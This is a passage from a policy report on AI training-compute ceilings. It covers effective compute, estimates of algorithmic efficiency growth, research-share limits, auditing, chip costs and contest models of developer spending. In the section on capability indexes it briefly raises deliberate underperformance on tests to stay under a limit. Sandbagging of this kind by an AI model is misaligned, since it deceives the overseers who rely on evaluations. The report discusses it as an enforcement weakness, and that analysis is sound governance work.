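To measure a model's effective compute, a regulator would choose a reference method, train models of several sizes with it, and record how the test score rises with compute. It would then test the new model, whose effective compute is the amount of compute the reference method needs to reach the same score.

A model's measured effective compute depends on the test. Mertens and colleagues find a 186-fold difference between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. A model could therefore be under the limit on one test and over it on another.

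The efficiency gain from a better method may also depend on scale. Pilz and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as a function that gives the performance achievable at each amount of compute. A single multiplier can describe the difference between two methods only if, at every level of performance, one needs the same multiple of the other's compute. Mertens and colleagues assume a constant multiplier within each sample, but they estimate that tenfold more compute raises log-odds by 1.10 among major developers' smaller models and by 0.47 among their larger ones.

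Small errors in estimating efficiency could have large consequences. By the formula, a twofold efficiency advantage raises an MMLU-Pro score near 50% by only about six percentage points, and a 10% advantage raises it by less than one point. If the regulator wants to hold both developers to 9 units but estimates the leader's efficiency at 1.8 instead of 2, it allows the leader $5 billion of compute. That is enough for 10 units, so the leader can again outdo the laggard and wins 97.5% of the time. If the regulator estimates the leader's efficiency at 2.2, the leader can reach only 8.2 units and wins about 2% of the time. In the lottery, an error of this size would hardly change the odds.

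### Why FLOP is easier to verify

Koopmanschap and Barten's table of proposed limits contains figures for total training operations, post-training operations, processing speed and chips, but none for effective compute. Some of the speed limits are stricter than the training ceilings proposed with them. For example, the table lists a maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s in the plan by Miotti and colleagues, and at that speed a developer would need more than three years to reach the plan's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP.

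Regulators don't currently verify FLOP either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the rules it examines rely on figures reported by developers. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has and how long they ran must also estimate their utilisation, the fraction of their maximum speed they achieved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that this estimate can be significantly wrong, and that a developer may find a way to use its chips more efficiently than the inspector expected. It proposes also checking physical signs of the chips' activity.

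An inspector who has found all of a developer's chips can calculate the most computation they could have done by multiplying their number by their maximum speed and running time. No similar calculation gives an upper limit on how good the developer's methods might be. To check those methods directly, the inspector would need access to code and data that the developer guards as trade secrets.

A developer can also calculate the FLOP of a planned run from the size of the model and the amount of data. This lets a regulator refuse permission before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute limits partly because such limits permit this early intervention.

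*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the main objection to FLOP as a measure, which is that it misses improvements from better data and methods. This matters more for a ceiling than for a reporting threshold, because a ceiling allows every model trained with less compute, however good the method, while a reporting threshold only picks out models for closer scrutiny.

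### Using a capability index instead

A government could limit the capability of the finished model instead of compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project, suggests measuring capability with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, along with private tests that would be harder to game. It also proposes giving outside evaluators access to models that companies use only internally. The main use of the measurements would be to adjust limits on how companies use their chips.

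In the contest, a hard limit on an index score works like a limit on effective compute, since both restrict how good a model may be. It would have the same levelling effect and could raise total spending under the same conditions, but it wouldn't require an estimate of anyone's compute or efficiency.

A developer near the limit would have reason to make its model underperform on the test. Private tests prevent a developer from training on the questions to raise its score, but they don't prevent deliberate underperformance. Al Ramiah and colleagues also reject tests as the primary threshold because no set of tests can cover every risk. An index is therefore more useful as a check on a compute limit than as a replacement for one. If scores rose quickly while reported FLOP stayed the same, a regulator would know that methods had improved or that someone had misreported the FLOP.

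Lifland and colleagues also propose making companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This delay limits capability without requiring an index, but it doesn't remove the leader's advantage, because a company whose newest model is better than the laggard's probably had a better one nine months ago too.

Their preferred rule would limit risk directly, for example to less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and outside experts would judge each company's risk. A company with a strong case that its work was safe could then advance faster than one without. They concede that such judgments are subjective, which makes the rule more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

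### Limits on the share used for research

Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with simpler minimums. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research with few exceptions. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including work to make models more capable. Auditors with access to the company's systems would check the split.

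A limit on research share covers work that a compute ceiling on each model misses, such as a long series of small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that limiting compute may slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to develop and test new algorithms through experiments.

But limiting developers to the same share of their chips still allows more training by the developer with more chips. Suppose two equally efficient developers have the usual prizes, and their chips allow up to $20 billion of training by the leader and $10 billion by the laggard. The table shows this report's calculations for the all-pay contest, with money in billions of dollars.

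| Share allowed for training | Leader's maximum | Laggard's maximum | Average total spending | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for both | 20 | 10 | 8.75 | 94% |
| 50% for both | 10 | 5 | 4.7 | 98% |
| 5% for both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Over 99.9% |
| 25% for the leader, 50% for the laggard | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |

The equal shares lower spending and make the leader safer. The unequal shares give both developers the same maximum, so they act like a raw-compute ceiling, and total spending is higher than it would be without a limit. In the lottery, the 5% limit leaves the leader's chance of winning at 67%, because the leader's chips and prize are both twice the laggard's.

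The 70% minimum also makes research depend on customers. Each unit of capability research requires at least 14 units of compute serving customers. A laggard that can't find customers for 70% of its chips must leave some idle, and idle chips don't count towards anyone's research. A new developer with excellent methods and no customers could do almost no research. It might rent its spare chips to others, but the rule would have to specify whether that counts as serving customers.

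Lifland and colleagues include a requirement to publish safety research so that auditors don't have to decide whether a project advances safety or capability. Publication discourages companies from using the safety share for secret capability work. It also gives the laggard access to anything useful that the leader publishes.

### Checking how companies use their chips

A share limit needs a reliable record of what each chip did. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could produce one:

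- The company logs every workload, including the chips and hours it used, who started it and what kind of work it was.
- It converts hours on different chips to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the work into capability research and everything else, using both AI and people.
- It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects it classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.
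- An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In their illustration, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute without a limit and 20% with one, while the share for serving customers rises to 51%. The 66% includes a small amount of customer use that the company later trains on. A rule that ignored such use would let a company count chips as serving customers while also using them to gather training data.

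Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition of capability research. They count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Two of the evasions that worry them most are using compute outside the company's records and labelling capability work as something else. They don't think the basic procedure could withstand companies trying to cheat, but argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%.

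If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error would be tolerable under a 20% limit, where a cheating company could reach 26%. But the minimums that Lifland and colleagues suggest leave only 5% for capability work, so the same error would let a company more than double that work without being caught.

Share limits also have a drawback even if nobody cheats, since slower research delays whatever good the next models would do. IFP, an American think tank, lists economic growth and new medical treatments among the possible losses. Its August 2026 proposal would therefore move compute away from automated AI research only after that research had crossed a defined danger threshold. Until then the leader could use its larger chip stock freely, and any lead it had built up would remain when the limit began.

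## How efficiency gains erode a fixed limit

A ceiling fixed in FLOP allows better models every year, because developers keep getting more from the same compute. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a ceiling of F FLOP allows F × g^t of effective compute after t years, relative to the methods in use when the ceiling took effect. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to 3×10^24 FLOP with the original methods after one year and 9×10^24 after two.

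The 10^24 ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore only delay the capabilities of a 10^27 run. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, developers would make up the thousandfold difference in log 1000 / log g years. The table gives the time to reach the equivalent of a 10^27 run under ceilings of 10^24 and 10^25, for several growth rates. The last column shows how low a 10^24 ceiling would have to be after three years to keep effective compute from rising.

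| Efficiency growth per year | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches 10^27 today | Years until 10^25 FLOP matches 10^27 today | Ceiling needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10.0 | 6.6 | 1.3×10^23 |
| 3× | 6.3 | 4.2 | 3.7×10^22 |
| 6× | 3.9 | 2.6 | 4.6×10^21 |
| 10× | 3.0 | 2.0 | 10^21 |
| 16× | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.4×10^20 |
| 60× | 1.7 | 1.1 | 4.6×10^18 |

Researchers have published estimates across this whole range. They disagree partly because the data are poor and partly because they are measuring different things.

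### Where the growth rates come from

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's later review of the field (2026), gives that figure a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. Ho also concedes that the 2024 paper wrongly treated all developers' methods as equally good at any one time, and that efficiency's true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

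A second estimate covers more kinds of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They assumed that C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data behind it. They estimated k, the benefit of extra compute when methods stay the same, from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and found an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

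The twelve Llama models strongly influence this result. The first family alone implies fivefold growth a year, the second fourfold and the third twentyfold, and the confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the third family's figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

The fastest estimates come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who is also the lead author of the 10^24 proposal. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, Scher fitted a line through the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on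 a weighted mean across scores.

Individual lines range from a twofold fall a year to a 30,000-fold one, and some are based on only two models. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a score about a week after Grok 3 first did, using far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, but methods had not improved tenfold in that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and one other heavily trained model lowers the mean to 44-fold and doesn't change the median. Newer models may also be better tuned to the tests, and many use more computation when they run, which makes their training look more efficient. Scher's final estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

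Catch-up is at first the more relevant measure for a ceiling, since the worry is that a small run will soon match a large one that already exists. But catch-up includes help from the larger model. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a big one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% of the compute. This kind of help mostly lets small models approach what larger ones can already do. If everyone stopped training above the ceiling, small models could quickly approach the best existing large models, but progress beyond that point would probably be slower.

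Estimates from 2026 differ widely on how fast efficiency grows. Ho now guesses that it grows tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds growth of only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. The two figures are compatible if most of the gain comes from better data. Patel and Han's experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) suggest that it does. The experiments compared changes in model design since GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with changes in training data, and the data appeared to matter more on what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation.

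### Whether the rates would hold under a ceiling

All these rates come from a period when developers were also training with more compute each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) argues that efficiency gains are hard to separate from compute growth because some methods help more at larger scale.

Researchers trained small language models and removed one modern technique at a time to see how much extra compute the model then needed. Most techniques saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Ho reads the results as showing a rise from about 6-fold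 at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3×10^16.

If this pattern holds for the larger runs of 2023, which used about 10^22 FLOP, efficiency had grown 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The move to Transformers and a better division of compute between model size and data account for 88% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, efficiency might have grown only 20-fold. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of discoveries may therefore come from developers reaching the scale at which a few discoveries have large effects.

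If that is right, a ceiling would slow efficiency growth as well as compute growth, and the top rows of the table are the better guide. But the largest experiments used models of about 30 million parameters, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating their results across roughly five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, and their analysis stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Ho observes that capabilities kept improving over the year to early 2026 although training compute hardly grew, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that with training compute held fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. On those figures, a ceiling would remove a little under half of the yearly progress.

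Researchers also need compute to find better methods. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." This supports Gundlach and colleagues' suggestion that limits on compute hinder discovery. However, a developer under a ceiling only needs methods that work at the ceiling, and it can lawfully test them there. It would mostly miss methods that only help above the ceiling, where it can't train. A limit on a company's total research compute would slow discovery much more than a limit on each training run.

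AI systems that do research could push the rate the other way. Economists and forecasters describe this possibility with a number r, where doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, automated research can keep speeding itself up. According to Ho, existing estimates lie on both sides of 1, and they leave out the gains that come only from larger training runs. Ho thinks a lack of compute will probably prevent runaway growth, but sees about a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year. At that pace, a 10^24 run would match today's 10^27 run in about seven months. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of training data would slow this acceleration but not stop it.

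Evidence on how much AI now contributes to improving algorithms is limited. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes many reports of such contributions but finds them hard to compare with human effort, and warns that people mostly report the successes. A training ceiling would not limit how many copies of an existing model a company runs as researchers, so it could prevent the automation of research only if it came into force before anyone had trained a model good enough to do the work.

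### The value of a private discovery

When every developer adopts a more efficient training method, their odds of winning the contest stay the same, but the ceiling allows more effective compute. A method that one developer keeps to itself also reopens the gap between developers that the ceiling had closed.

Suppose a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, which costs about $1 billion, limits both developers in the example with prizes of $40 billion and $20 billion. If their methods are equally efficient, each wins half the time. If the leader becomes 10% more efficient, it has more than a 99.9% chance of winning under the all-pay formulas, because it can always outdo a rival stuck at the ceiling. In the lottery, the same gain raises the leader's chance to 52%. Doubling its efficiency would raise it to 67%, and a tenfold gain would raise it to 91%.

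Such a discovery also has value without a ceiling. The next table shows how much a private doubling of efficiency adds to a developer's expected profit, in billions of dollars. The figures are calculated here from the contest formulas, assuming that the rival knows of the discovery but can't copy it.

| Contest | Developer that makes the discovery | Gain without a ceiling | Gain under a $1 billion ceiling |
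|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay | Leader | 10 | 20.5 |
| All-pay | Laggard | 0 | 10.5 |
| Lottery | Leader | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Lottery | Laggard | 2.8 | 3.3 |

The ceiling makes efficiency research far more valuable to both developers in the all-pay contest, but only to the laggard in the lottery. In the lottery, efficiency improves the leader's odds more with a ceiling than without one, but it no longer saves the leader much on compute, because the leader spends only $1 billion under the ceiling. AI is closer to the lottery, so these formulas alone don't show that a ceiling drives everyone into efficiency research. But a leader with spare chips can use them for experiments at little extra cost, so it may do more research even if each discovery is worth slightly less to it.

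### Keeping the limit tight

The simplest remedy is to lower the ceiling on a fixed schedule. If the schedule matches the growth in efficiency, effective compute stays level. But nobody knows the growth rate, and errors compound each year. Suppose the ceiling falls sixfold a year. If efficiency grows threefold a year, after three years developers have an eighth of the effective compute the government intended to allow. If it grows 16-fold a year, they have 19 times the intended amount. A published schedule also gives developers a reason to train their largest models early, before the limit drops.

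A regulator could instead adjust the ceiling as evidence arrives. A yearly review, like the one in Anthropic's framework, may be too slow for a ceiling, because at Ho's best guess effective compute would rise tenfold between reviews. The regulator would also have incomplete information, since a company that expects its efficiency discovery to lower the ceiling has a reason to hide it, at least until it has trained its next model. Lowering a common ceiling also doesn't remove a developer's private efficiency lead. If one developer doubles its efficiency and the regulator halves the ceiling, it still has twice its rival's effective compute.

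Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a co-author of that proposal, describes how this might work. Barnett would have states prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps developers train across scattered chips. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if a government recruited them into a secret programme. But researchers can move to countries that refuse inspections, and states might not open classified programmes to foreigners even if those programmes contain nothing forbidden.

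Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. The growth rates support this only if efficiency grows very fast or the ceiling was already close to a dangerous level. Effective compute rises tenfold in under seven months at 60-fold annual growth, but takes about two years at threefold growth. A research ban would also close the second route in the race if everyone obeyed it. Otherwise, it would make secret research more tempting. In the all-pay example, even a hidden 10% gain is worth about $20 billion to the leader.

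The last option is to tighten the rules when a model shows a specified dangerous capability. This trigger is tied to the danger itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of efficiency. But the model already exists when it fails the test. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, take up about one terabyte for the largest open models. Barnett points out that a developer can easily copy them, and that no one can prove to another state that every copy is gone. The trigger would therefore have to be well below the dangerous level, which is hard to arrange because researchers can't yet translate test scores into levels of risk.

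A falling ceiling with frequent revisions looks like the best of these remedies, since it applies before a model exists and doesn't require anyone to police ideas. Capability tests could help a regulator decide how fast to lower the ceiling. If models trained at the ceiling improved faster than expected, the next cut would need to be larger.

### Enforcement as the limit falls

Lowering the ceiling makes it harder to enforce, and so do efficiency gains under a fixed ceiling. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, then after two years the sixteen H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could match today's 10^24 FLOP run in about a week, rather than the two years it would take them now. The second column of the first table also shows how many years it would take until 100 H100s can match a four-month run that now takes 100,000.

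As the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks, Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to become intractable. A small facility looks much like any other building, employs few people and leaves little trace in public records. They expect monitoring of declared facilities to keep working, because inspectors can watch each chip and cut the power if necessary. Tracking new chips also remains reasonably effective as long as only a few factories can make them. An agreement that begins with good records of who owns which chips would therefore last longer than one that has to search for them later.

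Barnett warns that better methods for distributed training could let a developer spread a forbidden run across many small clusters, each of which is lawful. Inspectors could respond by lowering the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster or capping its memory, but then they would have to watch many more owners. Barnett thinks that if a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could probably no longer control AI through compute at all.

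How soon that might happen depends on the same uncertain rates. The hardware needed would fall from 100,000 H100s to one in about ten and a half years if efficiency grew threefold a year, and in five years if it grew tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest it could take longer, because methods that work best in huge runs may do little for a small hidden one. Gains from better data would be less reassuring if they don't depend on scale, since a small run would benefit too.

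A ceiling also changes who reaches a dangerous capability first. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders on compute to encounter it first, which gives society some time to build defences before smaller developers catch up. Under a ceiling, the largest companies can't get far ahead of the rest in training compute. If efficiency gains then bring the capability within the limit, every developer that has the new methods and can afford to train at the ceiling could reach it at about the same time. Society would have less time to build defences, unless the new methods stayed private.

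Lost control is also hard to regain. In Barnett's classification, governments can repair subverted monitoring and, with difficulty, track down chips that have spread, but they can almost never reverse algorithmic progress. Nobody can withdraw a method once it is public. Barnett therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips now, before they decide whether to impose a ceiling. That advice is sound even if efficiency grows slowly, because an inventory of chips is much less burdensome than a ceiling and is easier to compile while most of them are still in a few large data centres.

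## Cheaper hardware and more developers at a fixed ceiling

Cheaper chips make a compute ceiling cheaper to reach, but the ceiling still allows the same capability, because 10^27 operations train the same model whatever they cost. At p dollars per FLOP, a ceiling of F FLOP works as a spending cap of pF dollars, which falls with p even if the law stays the same.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper compute. More developers can afford a model of a given quality (the access effect), and each developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders normally stay ahead. A ceiling removes the performance effect for developers already at the limit but leaves the access effect, so smaller developers can catch up.

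### More developers at the cap

Without a cap, only the two contestants with the largest prizes spend anything, but Che and Gale show that a cap can draw in others. Number the prizes from largest to smallest, v1, v2 and so on. Under a cap m, there is an equilibrium in which k contestants spend m each and everyone else spends nothing, provided that

v_k / k > m > v_(k+1) / (k+1).

Each of the k contestants at the cap wins with probability 1/k. The first inequality means that even the contestant with the smallest prize makes money on average. The second means that one more entrant would lose money on average, since its chance of winning would be 1/(k+1). As with two contestants, a contestant that spends less than m always loses the contest.

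Suppose, as before, that the leader's prize is $40 billion and the laggard's is $20 billion. Suppose also that a third developer has a prize of $18 billion and five more have prizes of $16 billion each. The ceiling is 9×10^27 FLOP, which costs $9 billion at the 2025 price. The table shows what happens as that cost halves twice. The figures are this report's own calculations from Che and Gale's condition, with money in billions of dollars.

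| Cost of reaching the ceiling | Developers at the ceiling | Total spending | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected profit | Expected profit of the developer with a $20 billion prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | None | 15 | 75% | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 | 50% | 11 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 | 33% | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.25 | 7 | 15.75 | 14% | 3.5 | 0.6 |

Total spending is $2.25 billion, slightly more than with no ceiling. Total compute grows much faster than spending, from 1.8×10^28 FLOP with two developers to 6.3×10^28 with seven.

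Between the rows of the table, total spending falls as hardware gets cheaper, then jumps when another developer enters. As the cost of reaching the ceiling falls from $9 billion to $6 billion, the two developers' total falls from $18 billion to $12 billion. A third developer then enters, and the total returns to $18 billion. A government that saw spending fall for a year or two could therefore wrongly conclude that the ceiling was working better over time.

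The condition doesn't always determine which developers enter. With the ceiling at $5 billion, a developer with a $16 billion prize can take the third spot while the one with an $18 billion prize stays out. Developers therefore have a reason to order chips early and publicly, so that others give up on the remaining spots.

### Why spending returns to the value of one prize

When many rivals have the same prize v, the condition puts m between v/(k+1) and v/k, so total spending, km, is between vk/(k+1) and v. That is at least 87.5% of the prize with seven developers and at least 99% with a hundred. If the prize is $16 billion and the ceiling costs $150 million to reach, 106 developers train at the ceiling and spend $15.9 billion in total. Developers keep entering until one more could not expect to win enough to cover its costs, so together they spend almost the full value of one prize.

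Additional developers weaken the case for a strict ceiling because they raise total spending. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, which costs about $1 billion to reach, would limit two developers to a total of $2 billion. The eight developers in the example would spend $8 billion in total. If an unlimited number of developers could each gain $16 billion from winning, total spending would be about $16 billion, but this is unlikely because few organisations could gain that much. Once every serious rival is at the ceiling, cheaper chips lower total spending again.

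The lottery version of the contest gives a similar result without the jumps. By the standard formulas, all eight developers spend something even without a ceiling, and the total is $15.8 billion. Ceilings that cost $9 billion, $4.5 billion and $2.25 billion to reach lower the total only to $15.7 billion, $15.1 billion and $14.3 billion, because the smaller developers spend more when the ceiling limits the leader. The leader's chance of winning falls from 60% without a ceiling to 16% under the $2.25 billion ceiling.

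### What it costs to reach a threshold

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the cost of reaching a fixed ceiling halves every 1.7 years, so the $9 billion ceiling in the example would cost $2.25 billion after about three and a half years. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses purchase prices and the maximum speeds in chips' specifications, so developers who rent chips may see a different trend.

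GPU rents rose sharply in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that renting an H100 cost 35% more in October than in January, and renting the newer B200 cost 120% more. A Russian article on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), puts the H100's rise at 54% and adds that rents had first fallen by about 23%. The Straits Times' *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* reports that purchase prices are rising too, and that many servers shipped from early 2027 will cost over 15% more, mainly because memory chips have become so expensive. A fixed ceiling therefore became more expensive to reach during 2026, at least for developers who rent, whatever the longer trend.

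*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of a training run by assuming that chips run at 15% to 35% of their maximum speed and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The table applies the ends of these ranges to three compute levels. The last column instead uses $4.50 an hour, which the cloud company Nebius has charged for an H100 without a long contract since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

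| Training compute | At Grok 4's cost per FLOP | With Denain and Wu's assumptions | With an H100 at $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | $12–56 million | $36–84 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | $120–560 million | $360–840 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1 billion | $1.2–5.6 billion | $3.6–8.4 billion |

The figures in the last column are probably too high for a developer large enough to train at 10^27 FLOP, which would negotiate a better price than Nebius's. They may be about right for a newcomer that wants to reach 10^25 FLOP once.

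The final run is also only part of what a developer must pay for to enter the race. Denain and Wu estimate that it accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. At those shares, research compute costs a developer four to ten times as much as its final run alone.

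If each developer in the example also needs $2 billion of experiments before a $2.25 billion run is worthwhile, then by Che and Gale's condition only three developers train at the ceiling instead of seven. Newcomers may be able to skip some experiments by copying what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's larger share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

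### How many models have passed the thresholds

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it can't rule out. The list stops in mid-2025. Only two models on it have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3 at 4.6×10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26. Epoch AI describes the Claude Opus 4 estimate as speculative. Grok 4 is a third model above 10^26 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025. The table gives their median for the total number of models above each level, with the 90% interval in brackets.

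| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecast for 10^25 has held up so far, since by mid-2025 the count was already within the range for the end of that year. Three models are publicly estimated to be above 10^26, which is at the very bottom of the forecast range. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projected about ten by 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, which also looks high against the public estimates.

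Developers may have trained more such models without disclosing their compute, or they may have chosen smaller runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* supports the second explanation. It describes companies that use much of their compute for experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long run. It also notes that Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model but didn't seem much better than smaller competitors.

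If Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 is right, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would by then affect about 27 models that would otherwise exceed it. Some would come from the same company, so fewer developers than models would be at the ceiling.

### Limits on entry besides money

The amount of hardware a ceiling requires matters as much as its price. A four-month run of 9×10^27 FLOP needs 1.6 million H100s, slightly more than the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the largest known data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Seven developers couldn't all train at that ceiling today, even if each had the money. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to the same source, and The Straits Times reports that labour shortages and local opposition have disrupted many projects.

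A 10^27 run needs only about 180,000 H100s for four months, so the largest data centre could carry out eight at once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom alone shipped chips equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, enough for eleven more. The world therefore has enough chips for many developers to train at this lower ceiling, but a newcomer has to compete for them with much larger customers. Money alone can't quickly relieve a shortage like the one in 2025, when, Epoch AI found, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors in one unit.

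Export controls keep some developers from buying the best chips. According to Epoch AI, trade data is consistent with smugglers having brought more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At $26,000 each, $3 billion would buy about 115,000 H100s, which could perform 10^27 FLOP in a little over six months.

Cheaper hardware doesn't lower researchers' salaries. In an older breakdown by Epoch AI, hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a frontier model and research staff 29–49%. On those figures, halving the price of hardware would cut the total by only a quarter to a third. Pilz and colleagues also caution that a large training run is a hard engineering problem, and that developers can turn compute into performance only if they have enough data. At a low ceiling, compute would be easier to buy than data or talent, so data and talent are likely to limit the number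 of strong developers.

### Monitoring and agreement at a crowded ceiling

Kumar and Manning warn that growing numbers of models could overwhelm regulators, who could respond by easing the duties on less risky models or excluding them. Raising a reporting threshold would do the same. But a government can't relieve regulators by raising a ceiling, because that would permit the training the ceiling was meant to prevent. Kumar and Manning also find that the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run should stay at about 15 a year, because the largest run keeps growing. A ceiling would stop that growth, so the number of models near the limit would rise.

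Every developer at the ceiling could exceed it by training for longer on the chips it already has. If each has an independent 2% chance a year of doing so undetected, the annual chance of at least one undetected violation is 4% with two developers and 13% with seven.

The incentive to cheat also grows as more developers reach the ceiling. In the all-pay contest, a developer that secretly goes slightly over the ceiling wins for certain. For the developer with a $20 billion prize, cheating is worth an extra $10 billion when two developers are at the ceiling and $17 billion when seven are. It expects a profit of only $0.6 billion if all seven comply, so it has little to lose if the agreement collapses.

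In the lottery, which is closer to AI, small violations bring little benefit, and the leader has most of the incentive to cheat. The leader would gain less than $0.1 billion by secretly exceeding a $9 billion ceiling, but about $4 billion by exceeding a $2.25 billion one. To gain that $4 billion, it would have to spend about $10 billion, more than four times the limit, and inspectors should find a violation that large easier to detect than a small one.

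One objection is that training at a crowded ceiling is a poor investment. With seven developers at the ceiling, a developer whose prize is $16 billion spends $2.25 billion for an average profit of $36 million, and it loses the full $2.25 billion six times out of seven. If investors demanded an expected return of 20%, only five developers would enter. Seven developers with similar models would also compete on price, which would make winning less valuable. If this competition halved every prize, three developers would train at the ceiling.

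The objection is convincing about the number of entrants, which the condition probably overstates. But it doesn't reverse the trend, because a lower cost still makes room for more developers, whatever return they require. The objection also applies less to government-backed developers, which may care more about having a leading model than about profit.

Lowering the ceiling to offset efficiency gains would speed up entry. If a government cut the ceiling to a third each year while chips improved by 49%, the cost of reaching it would fall about 4.5-fold a year. That cost would drop from $9 billion to about $2 billion in one year, instead of the nearly four years it would take with a fixed ceiling.

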